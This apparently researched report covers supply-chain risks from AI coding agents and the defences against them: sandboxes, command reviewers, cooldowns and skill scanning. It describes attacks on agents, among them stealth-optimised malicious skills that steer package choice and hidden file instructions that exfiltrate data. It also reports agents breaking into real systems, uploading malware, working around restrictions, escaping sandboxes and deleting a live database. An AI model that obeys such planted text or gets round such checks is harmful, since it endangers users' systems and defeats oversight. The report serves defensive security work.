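Planted text can also be subtler than a direct order. In *Trust Me, Import This*, Liu, Hsu and colleagues (2026) studied what they call dependency steering, in which a malicious skill steers an agent towards a package the attacker chose while the agent does ordinary programming work. The attacker only has to publish a skill that people will load, without changing the model or the user's request. The skill then affects every later task for which the agent uses it, whereas a poisoned web page affects only the agents that read it.

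The simplest version adds a line telling the agent to prefer a package called, say, awesome_request for anything involving the web. Liu and colleagues found that this often worked moderately well but was easy to spot. They therefore built a program that tries many small edits to a harmless skill and keeps those that work best. Another language model scores each edit on three things:

- Inclusion, from 1 to 10, is how fully the agent adopts the attacker's package. A passing mention scores low, and an install command with working code scores high.
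- Stealth, from 0 to 1, is how far the edit resembles a professional company's security policy.
- Fluency, from 0 to 1, is how natural the writing is.

The program multiplies the stealth and fluency scores by ten, then takes a weighted average of all three scores. With equal weights, an edit that scored 9, 0.8 and 0.9 would get (9 + 8 + 9) / 3, or about 8.7. A veto can reduce the result to 1 if the edit contains the package's name in plain text, so the most successful edits have to lead the model to the name indirectly.

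The success rate is the share of ordinary tasks in which the chosen package appears in the agent's code, install commands or lists of dependencies. Liu and colleagues found high rates across several models and kinds of task. They also found that both skill scanners and language models acting as auditors had difficulty detecting the edited skills.

The models named in the experiments, including Llama-3.1, Phi-4-mini and Qwen2.5-Coder, are much weaker than those behind today's leading agents. Stronger models might reject odd recommendations more often, or might follow a skill more faithfully, so their rates could be lower or higher. The experiments also stopped when the model wrote the package's name. An agent would still have to install the package, and a person or another program might stop it.

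An agent has already added real malware to a project. ReversingLabs found a malicious package, @validate-sdk/v2, in an automated cryptocurrency trading program. The package looked like a data-checking tool but stole secrets, which gave the attackers access to users' wallets. It entered the project on 28 February in a change that listed Anthropic's Claude Opus as co-author. The credit shows the model helped write the change, but not whether it chose the package itself, followed planted instructions or did what its user asked.

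### Genuine instructions that lead to a stranger's package

An agent can also install malware by following accurate-looking instructions from a company it has good reason to trust. In August 2026 an Israeli startup called Pandex demonstrated this using llms.txt, a file that summarises a website's contents for language models and often includes installation steps for the company's software.

*AIエージェント向け「llms.txt」にサプライチェーンリスク* (三村, 2026), a Japanese news report, describes a search by the researcher Alon Hertz that started with about 15,000 companies. He found llms.txt files, or longer versions called llms-full.txt, on 6,214 working domains, including those of defence contractors, Fortune 500 companies and large technology firms. On 120 of the domains, about one in 50, a file referred to at least one package or web domain that nobody had registered. Anyone could have registered those names and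 decided what an agent would download from them.

Reports of the experiment differ on some numbers. Schneier (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks*, gives a total of 8,265 files, while Tom's Hardware's *Researchers easily trick Fortune-500 companies' AI agents into running arbitrary code* gives 8,565 and counts 237 faulty references. The difference in file counts looks like a typing error. The 237 references are consistent with 120 sites, because one file can contain several references.

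The missing packages belonged to six registries, including npm and PyPI. Some domains had expired, and others were abandoned addresses at hosting companies such as Vercel and Netlify. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* lists several possible causes, such as renamed packages, copying mistakes and errors a language model made when writing documentation. A package name that a model invented can therefore end up in a company's official instructions.

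The researchers registered a handful of the names and published harmless packages that sent a message back when they ran. The first message arrived within four minutes, from what the researchers identified as a Fortune 500 company. A message from another Fortune 500 company followed within an hour, and a few dozen more came later from large companies and startups. The researchers didn't break in any further or steal data, and they withheld the companies' names while the companies fixed the problem.

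Speed alone would be weak evidence, because security scanners also download and run new packages within minutes. But the test packages also recorded which programs had started each installation, and these included Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Nous Research's Hermes. It's unclear how many installations each agent started, or how often a person had approved the command.

Pandex also tested five set-ups of leading models and two command-line agents in a laboratory. In some cases the task gave only a software company's name, and the agent found the company's documentation by itself and installed the unregistered package named there. Schneier quotes an interview in which Hertz told a reporter, "Agents treat vendor docs as ground truth and don't question them".

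### How somebody took a name from Clerk's instructions

Someone else had already claimed one of the names. Clerk, which makes login software for websites, offers a tool that developers run by typing `npx` followed by the tool's name. npx, a program that comes with npm, runs the tool if it is already in the project. Otherwise, it downloads a package of that name from the npm registry and runs that.

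Clerk's tool came inside the package @clerk/eslint-plugin. A developer who had installed that package would get the real tool, but one who hadn't would get whatever was on npm under the tool's name. This resembles dependency confusion, except that the victim's instructions came from the company's own website. Clerk has since changed the instructions to specify the package that contains the tool.

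OSV's *MAL-2026-11069* (2026) appears to describe the package that took the name clerk-next-fix-auth-protection. The package's two versions date from July and had no working code apart from install scripts that sent the user's name, the machine's name and the current folder to an outside server. The entry doesn't identify the publisher, who may have been a criminal looking for targets or a researcher testing the same idea as Pandex.

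The entry lists the package as a typosquat, but no one had to mistype anything. npm 12 would probably have skipped these install scripts. That wouldn't have stopped a better-made attack, because npx runs the package after downloading it.

This differs from prompt injection because the company writes the instruction in good faith, and it becomes dangerous only when somebody else claims the name. A filter that looks for planted instructions would therefore miss it. webhosting.today's *The file nobody watches* (2026) found that none of the 110 llms.txt files it examined had a signature or hash, and that the format's specification makes no provision for either. But signing would not solve this problem, because Clerk wrote its own file and a signature on it would have been valid.

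Agents rarely read llms.txt files. Ahrefs' *97% of llms.txt Files Never Get Read (137,000 Sites Analyzed)* found that 97% of the files received no requests in May 2026, though Claude Code ranked second among the AI tools that fetched the rest. Files with planted instructions also seem rare. Common Crawl, which archives much of the web, analysed 584,107 llms.txt files and found prompt injections in only a few.

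The experiment didn't compare agents with people, who might well have copied the same command from the same company's website. It more strongly suggests that mistakes are less likely to be noticed when the instructions are read mainly by agents. A person who follows faulty instructions on an ordinary web page may complain to the company, but few people read llms.txt, so an error there can last until somebody exploits it.

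### How closely people check

Anthropic's *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users approved 93% of the agent's permission requests. Bonné and colleagues' study of Android permissions found a lower approval rate, 84%, but a developer who has just asked an agent to do something has good reason to let it continue.

Many users stop answering the requests altogether. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code let it run every command without asking in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for around 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

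Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. That may be a sensible way to catch an agent that has misunderstood its task, but it works poorly against a malicious package, because an install script can copy the user's keys before anyone notices the command.

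An approval rate doesn't show whether people refuse the harmful commands, which may be a tiny fraction of the total. Researchers could test this by inserting harmful commands among ordinary ones and counting how many people approve them. A controlled study of this kind is hard to find. The closest is *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2023), in which 30 professional developers did programming tasks, some with an AI tool trained to suggest insecure code. Those who used a chatbot-like tool were more likely to put insecure code in their programs than those who used simple autocompletion or no tool. The study was small and tested code rather than commands.

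Even an attentive person would struggle to judge many install commands. `npm install` followed by a name looks the same whether the package is safe or not. If an agent has already added the package to package.json, it may ask for approval to run just `npm install`, with no name to check. In the Clerk case, a careful reviewer might have compared the command with the company's own instructions and found that they matched.

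### When the agent does the attacking

Besides the dangers from mistakes and outsiders, an agent can do harm while pursuing the task it was given. Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests of their hacking ability. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but the tests were misconfigured and gave them internet access.

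In one of these incidents, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, where strangers might install it. Unlike everyone else in this section, the agent was publishing software rather than installing it. A rule about which packages an agent may install would not have prevented this, but a working block on network access would have.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concluded that the models had behaved badly and not merely been misinformed, since they had discounted evidence that the systems were real and recklessly continued. Anthropic found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done. It had an interest in the result because it was assessing its own product, though the conclusion was unfavorable.

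The models were supposed to attack something in these tests, so the results are weak evidence of how often an agent would do this while building a website. A second report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), covers a wider range of work. Anthropic found that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

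Anthropic described the effects as minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. One of the actions had gone unreported for about two months. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 had submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, which the police marked as spam.

Agents' habit of working around restrictions also matters when they install software. If an installer refuses a package because it's too new or has no valid signature, a person might give up or ask a colleague, but an agent trying to finish its task might look for an option that turns off the check, download the file some other way, or copy the code directly into the project. How often agents bypass package checks is an open question.

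### An agent can read the whole package

Agents have a large advantage over people because they can read code cheaply. The 1.46 million lines of Python that Ding and Stevens counted would take one person about 2,900 hours to read. Models process text in short fragments called tokens. If a line averages ten tokens and a million tokens cost $5, a model could read all the lines for about $73.

Reading updates costs even less. The project with 871 packages in the earlier example would have 5,226 updates a year, or about 267,000 changed lines, which would cost around $13 to read. The true cost would be higher, for the same reasons as with human readers, but most companies could afford even ten times as much.

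Reading code is useful only if the model can recognise malware. Results from malware scanners are encouraging. If PyGuard's false-alarm rate in its trial on new PyPI packages also held for updates, the project in the example would get about nine false alarms a year, few enough for a person to investigate each one.

A model also helped during a real attack. Callum McMahon, who reported the malicious version of LiteLLM to PyPI, published his conversation with Claude in *My minute-by-minute response to the LiteLLM malware attack* (2026). His machine had begun to fail, and he asked Claude to help find out why. Claude examined the package in a separate container, confirmed that it contained malicious code and suggested whom to contact at PyPI. The malware had already run on McMahon's machine, so this help came too late to protect him, but it shortened the attack for others.

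To protect the user, an agent has to read the code before running any of it. With npm, it can use `npm pack` to download a registry package as a file without installing it, then read that file and install from it. Agents generally don't do this unless told to. Reading the package also misses malware that comes from another server, as with function-flag, and may miss code disguised as test data, as with xz.

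The package may also contain a prompt injection, such as a comment in a suspicious file with an instruction for the model to run a command. If the agent reading the package can use the shell and access the user's keys, reading it could be enough to start the attack.

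## Which protections can carry over to commands written by AI agents?

Limits on what a program can access carry over best to agents' commands, because they work whether or not anyone recognises a command as dangerous. Signatures and waiting periods still help protect the packages that a command downloads, but they are little help in judging the command itself. Companies have also begun using a second AI model to review each command before it runs. In one large test, such a reviewer caught far more dangerous commands than people did, but reviewers often miss harm that isn't visible in the command's text.

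### How a command differs from a package

A package is a fixed file with a publisher and a history. Many people receive the same copy, so when one user discovers malware in it, the rest benefit. An agent writes a command once, for one machine, after reading a combination of requests, files and error messages that no one else has.

Even a common command can do different things on different machines. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean && make`, which normally removes a project's old build files and builds it again. A file in the project defines what "clean" removes, so the command might delete the build folder in one project and the source code and its entire history in another.

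Most protections for packages need at least one property that a command lacks:

| Protection | Fixed file? | Known publisher? | History? | Others with the same copy? | What it can cover when an agent writes the command |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signing | Yes | Yes | No | No | The model, agent program, skill or downloaded package |
| Reputation | No | Yes | Yes | Helps | The model version, or the publisher of a skill or package |
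| Reproducible builds | Yes | No | No | Yes | Downloaded packages |
| Registry scanning | Yes | No | Helps | Helps | Skills and downloaded packages |
| Cooldowns | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Downloaded packages |
| Limits on access | No | No | No | No | The command and every program it starts |

### What signatures, reputation and logs can show

An AI company could sign every command its model writes, much as a build service signs a release. The signature would prove which model wrote the command and that nobody had changed it since. That could help investigators, but a mistaken command would have a valid signature too.

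Signing is more useful for things that stay the same, such as the agent program or a skill, than for a tool that runs on another company's server. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* warns that such a tool can change at any time after the user approves it, whereas users can read a local tool's code and stick to one version.

A model version can gain a reputation because many people use it, but its results also depend on the task and the wording of the request. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of wording by changing only the instruction. They wrote 69 tasks based on real incidents and known tool behaviour, such as deleting an old branch of a project, with 32 versions of the instruction for each. The clearest version named the exact thing to change, while the vaguest used phrases like "the old one". Five combinations of model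 and agent program attempted the tasks without anyone approving their commands.

When the agents acted, they changed the wrong thing or went further than necessary in 55.8–67.8% of runs, depending on the combination. Hints that an action would affect a live system did little to prevent this. Most of the instructions were deliberately vague, so these rates don't apply to ordinary work. But a model's good record with clear instructions is weak evidence of what it will do with unclear ones.

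A good record may not carry over to the next version either. Anthropic says its more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding ways around restrictions. It has seen Claude models escape a sandbox to finish a task.

Nobody can reproduce a command the way Debian rebuilds a package, because a model may answer the same request differently each time. A complete log is a partial substitute, since it lets an investigator see what the agent read and ran. But a record of the agent's conversation isn't complete. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that when an agent runs a script from a skill, it normally sees only the script's output, not its code. The paper cites a demonstration in which a skill sent out an entire codebase and left the audit log empty. Anthropic notes that if planted text leads an agent to send data to an attacker, even an accurate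 log shows only a successful, authorised request.

The other partial substitute is to have another model check the command. This is more like a code review than a rebuild, because there is no single correct output to compare the command with. Two models with similar training might also make the same mistake.

Nobody else would examine an agent's command during a cooldown, so delaying the command would achieve nothing. A package cooldown still covers anything the command installs from a registry, unless the agent turns it off.

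### Agent sandboxes

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes a sandbox for Claude Code with two limits. Commands can change files only in the current folder, and they can reach the internet only through a proxy, a separate program that checks each address against a list of approved domains. If a command needs another domain, the user decides whether to allow it. The operating system enforces these limits, so they also apply to any program the command starts, including a package's install script.

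A sandbox needs to limit both network and file access. Without the network limit, malware could send out the user's login keys for other machines. Without the file limit, it could escape the sandbox and then reach the network.

Anthropic reports that the sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%. Someone who used to see 50 prompts a day would see about eight, and might read them more carefully. Lists of approved commands can leave many more interruptions. *Aegis OS* (2026), which proposes a different system, used records of real coding sessions and found that an ordinary list interrupted the user on 28.54% of the agent's actions.

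An internal test at Anthropic in February 2026 is better evidence that a sandbox is needed than a drop in permission prompts, which doesn't prove that a sandbox prevents harm. A researcher tricked an employee into starting Claude Code with a prompt that looked like routine set-up instructions. One step told Claude to read the employee's Amazon cloud credentials and send them to an outside server, and Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. It had little reason to be suspicious, because the request came from its own user. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file and network access would work in this situation.

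Exceptions can undo these limits. Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, ran code in a virtual machine behind a proxy. The proxy's list of allowed addresses included Anthropic's servers because the product needed them. Someone outside the company showed that a file with hidden instructions could make Claude upload the user's other files to those servers with the attacker's key, which sent them to the attacker's account. Anthropic now rejects requests that don't carry the virtual machine's own token.

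A sandbox can also start too late. Anthropic received three reports of flaws that let code run before the user had agreed to trust a folder. In the simplest case, a project's settings file contained a command that Claude Code ran at startup.

Written rules are a weaker alternative. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) compared a file of rules with a gate that refused forbidden requests, using four coding agents. The gate refused requests in 5 of 90 steps. One agent tried a forbidden request with every credential it could find, including an administrator's token from a backup file, and the gate refused it seven times. But with neutral instructions and no gate, agents attempted something forbidden in only 4 of 60 runs. The experiment was inconclusive by its own preset criteria.

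### Automatic review of commands

A sandbox can't judge whether a permitted action is sensible, so some companies add an automatic reviewer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how its version works:

1. Actions that only read files go ahead without review. So do edits inside the project folder, which users can check through version control.
2. A model makes a quick decision about everything else, including most shell commands. Its instructions tell it to block an action if in doubt.
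3. If the quick check would block the action, the model examines it again and reasons about it before deciding.
4. If the model still blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person takes over.

The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so the agent can't talk the reviewer into approving something. It also removes tool output because it might contain a prompt injection.

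Auto mode became the default for many Claude Code users in August 2026, and *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) says it is now the built-in starting mode on every plan.

How often auto mode misses something dangerous depends heavily on the test. The table combines Anthropic's early results with those in its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) and in an outside evaluation, *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026).

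| Test | Dangerous actions missed | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 52 real cases in which Claude went too far | 17% | Anthropic |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | 5.7% | Anthropic |
| Dangerous commands also shown to 1,053 people | 11% | Anthropic |
| Artificial attacks, after improvements to the reviewer | 7% | Anthropic |
| Deliberately ambiguous requests | 81% | Ji and colleagues |

The 17% figure is based on only about nine missed actions, so the true rate for such cases could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of these misses, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. The reviewer also mistakenly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees.

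The test with 1,053 people is the best evidence of whether anyone notices a harmful command among ordinary ones. Anthropic hired professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They may have been less careful than usual because they weren't working on their own projects, and Anthropic was testing its own product.

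Apollo Research, an AI safety company, created the artificial attacks by inserting harmful actions into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic used some of the results to improve the reviewer, and the share of attacks the reviewer missed fell from 12% to 7%.

Anthropic also hired Trajectory Labs to try 72 prompt injections ten times each. None succeeded against the three Claude models tested with auto mode on. But the attacks worked only 0.09% of the time on Anthropic's latest models even without auto mode, so most of this result comes from the models' own resistance. Automatic review made a larger difference in OpenAI's Codex, where the attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol 5.83% of the time with review and 19.03% with full access. The attacks were tailored to an older Claude model, so attacks tailored to a newer one might succeed more often.

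In the blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than constant prompts but wants more independent confirmation. He describes a package whose instructions tell the agent to download some files before running the tests. The download command looks routine but runs a second, malicious package. Willison doubts that any version of auto mode could prevent this, because the reviewer would have to know what was in the second package. He prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm.

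Ji, Li and colleagues tested an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, on requests such as cancelling a user's old jobs on a shared computer system where other people had similar jobs. Of the agent's 253 actions, 36.8% were file edits, which auto mode didn't review. When the agent couldn't find the command it needed, it sometimes edited the system's records directly. Even among the actions it reviewed, auto mode missed 70.3% of the unsafe ones and blocked 31.9% of the safe ones. These requests deliberately put permitted and forbidden targets side by side, so the results don't contradict Anthropic's 17% figure.

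### Judging a command by what it does

Wu and colleagues built Caper, a reviewer that checks a command's effects. It saves a copy of the agent's container, blocks the network and runs the command. Caper then sends another model a short report of which files changed, which passwords or keys the command read and which addresses it tried to contact. If the model approves, Caper keeps the result. Otherwise it restores the saved copy and sends the agent the reason.

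Wu and colleagues wrote 102 tasks in which an innocent-looking command started a program that deleted or overwrote a file, and paired each with a task in which the same command started a harmless program. Harm occurred in 71.6% of the dangerous tasks with no reviewer, 62.7% with auto mode and 7.8% with Caper, which gives a reviewing model a report of the command's effects. Caper blocked a command in only 1.0% of the harmless tasks. Without the report, the same model blocked 61.8% of the harmless tasks because it couldn't tell the two programs apart.

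Caper's advantage was smaller in a broader set of 682 tasks, where harm occurred in 14.8% with auto mode and 6.7% with Caper. Caper added about half a second to each approved command, on top of roughly three seconds for the model's decision.

A trial run also has limits. Caper can restore files but can't recall a message that has left the machine, so it blocks the network. Many installations need the network, so someone would have to allow access to the registry. Malware could also detect the trial or delay its attack, and neither set of tasks included an attacker who tried this.

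### KTH's rule against piping downloads into a shell

Some commands are risky enough to forbid. In June 2026, Monperrus, a researcher at KTH Royal Institute of Technology, published a rule that stops Claude Code from piping a downloaded script into a shell. Claude Code can pass each command to a checking program before running it. His checker uses Semgrep, a code scanner, to work out the command's structure. If a download program feeds its output directly into a shell, the checker blocks the command and returns a message telling the agent to download and inspect the script first.

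Filters that only search a command's text are unreliable because the same action can be written in many ways. Analysing the command's structure is better, but the published test used too few commands to estimate an error rate. In that test, a rule based on structure blocked all five dangerous commands and allowed both safe ones. The rule would also block the install command that Anthropic recommends for Claude Code.

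Monperrus acknowledges that an agent can still save the script to a file and then run it. Saving it leaves a copy that a person or the agent can read and that an investigator can find later, but it doesn't make the script safe. A hash would be a stronger check, but Monperrus notes that few projects publish one.

The rule therefore enforces one good habit, but its value, like that of written instructions, depends partly on whether the agent responds by reading the script.

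### Skill marketplaces

Marketplaces for agent skills are the closest thing agents have to a package registry of their own. A skill is a fixed set of files with a publisher and many users, so most package protections could apply. Attackers have already reused their methods from npm and PyPI. Li and colleagues describe a campaign called ClawHavoc, involving at least 1,184 skills in February 2026. The marketplace let any account more than a week old publish, and one malicious skill reached the top of its category.

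*ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) examined 67,453 skills on ClawHub, the registry for the agent OpenClaw, as they stood on 31 May. ClawHub runs three scanners on each skill, and a language model then uses the results and other information to reach a verdict. The model classified 206 of the skills as malicious.

| Scanner | What it examines | All skills flagged | Flagged among the 206 judged malicious |
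|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | Files, using about 70 antivirus programs | 7.75% | 150 |
| Static analysis | Suspicious patterns in code and text | 6.57% | 26 |
| SkillSpector | Instructions and the access a skill needs | 48.71% | 14 |

The three scanners rarely agreed. Of the 35,600 skills that at least one scanner flagged, only 468 got a warning from all three, and 81.9% got one from a single scanner. They disagreed largely because they look for different things. VirusTotal can find a password stealer among a skill's files, while SkillSpector can find instructions that give an agent too much power. Many of SkillSpector's warnings concern legitimate access, such as a skill openly copying meeting notes to the user's computer. Blocking everything SkillSpector flagged would remove about a third of the skills that ClawHub judged clean.

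We can't tell from these figures which scanner is most accurate, because the verdicts also came from a model and the published data has no human judgements to compare them with. The model's input included the scanners' results, so VirusTotal's apparent success may partly reflect its influence on the verdicts. The researchers work for the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, which makes SkillSpector.

*After the Party* (2026) adds that having a scanner doesn't prove it works, and that a registry that doubles in size within months can outgrow its checks.

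Checking a skill's dependencies is harder still. *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (2026) found that 44.3% of the 48,682 skills on ClawHub in March contained executable code. But most skills had no file listing their dependencies, and a standard scanner could check only 3,188 skills.

A skill can also become dangerous after somebody has reviewed it. Li and colleagues describe a script that lists a package without specifying a version, so if a malicious release is published after the review, the script installs it on its next run. Specifying exact versions and hashes prevents this, and a cooldown at least delays it. Neither helps if the skill tells the agent to download code from a website.

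Changes to the skill itself pose a similar problem. Li and colleagues warn that a user's approval is tied to a skill's identity rather than a particular version, so it also covers a malicious update. Tying approval to a hash of the skill's contents would fix this, much as pnpm lets developers approve install scripts for a single version of a package.

A skill can include a list of the tools it may use. Claude Code enforces this list, but Anthropic's toolkit for building other agents ignores it. A reviewer might therefore approve a skill because of a restriction that has no effect on the user's machine.

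Removing a bad skill is also difficult. During a July 2026 campaign that reached more than 1.7 million installations, hosting companies took down the malicious skills within 12 hours of a warning, but copies remained in other repositories, on mirror sites and on users' machines.

ClawHub has proposed signing for skills but had not introduced it when Koc and colleagues wrote. *Scan Before You Install* (2026) suggests a shared marketplace with common checks, which would cover skills that separate catalogues currently miss. The marketplace would still have to deal with skills that are dangerous only in combination.

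### One task through all the controls

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to add a library that reads PDF invoices, install a separate program that the library needs, and delete the old files. The agent works in a sandbox where it can change the project folder, download from npm and reach one approved website, but has no passwords or keys. npm uses a seven-day cooldown and checks provenance, and a second model reviews each command.

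The agent starts by choosing a library, and it may invent the name. If nobody has registered that name, npm returns an error. If an attacker registered it yesterday, the cooldown blocks the package because every version is too new. If the attacker registered it last year, the cooldown doesn't help, and neither does a signature check, because attackers can sign their own packages. Someone would have to notice that the package had few users and an unknown publisher. The command reviewer may miss this, since it sees the name and the programmer's request but not the package's contents.

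Suppose the name is right but the library's latest release, published a day ago, is malicious. The cooldown makes npm choose an older version. A lockfile wouldn't help, because the project has never used this library.

A malicious release with a valid signature passes the provenance check, as the TanStack packages would have. If the release is only a day old, the cooldown still stops it. If it has been out for two weeks and nobody has noticed the malware, it passes both checks. The sandbox then keeps the malware away from the programmer's keys and the attacker's server, but the malware can still change the project's code, which the programmer may later run outside the sandbox.

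The library's website offers an installer script for the separate program and a command that pipes it into a shell. KTH's rule blocks the command, so the agent downloads the script and reads it. The cooldown doesn't apply, because the script isn't a registry release. The installer may fail, because the sandbox stops it from changing anything outside the project folder. The programmer then has to decide whether to make an exception.

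Finally, the agent deletes last year's invoices instead of the old temporary files the programmer meant. Package signatures, malware scans and cooldowns don't help, because there is no attack. The sandbox protects files elsewhere on the machine but not the invoices in the project folder.

The reviewer might block the deletion, because under Anthropic's rules a vague request doesn't authorise large, irreversible deletions. But the results for ambiguous requests suggest that the reviewer could easily miss this one. A trial run like Caper's would be more likely to help, since the report would show the invoices disappearing. Cowork also has a setting that lets an agent read and write in a folder without deleting anything, though the agent might still be able to overwrite a file.

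The table assumes that the attacker registered the invented name yesterday and that the signed release is two weeks old:

| Control | Invented name | Day-old malicious release | Validly signed bad release | Mistaken deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provenance check | No | Only if the expected provenance is missing | No | No |
| Seven-day cooldown | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Malware scan | Perhaps | Perhaps | Perhaps | No |
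| Review of the command's text | Perhaps | Unlikely | Unlikely | Perhaps |
| Trial run with a report of effects | Perhaps | Perhaps | Perhaps | Probably |
| Sandbox without keys | Limits the harm | Limits the harm | Limits the harm | Only outside the project folder |
| Folder that forbids deletion | No | No | No | Yes |

A backup would also let the programmer recover the invoices. Version control can restore only files already saved in it, so the rest need a separate copy somewhere the agent can't reach. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* describes a 2026 incident at PocketOS, which supplies software to car rental businesses. An agent reportedly meant to be working on a test system deleted the company's live database and its backups.
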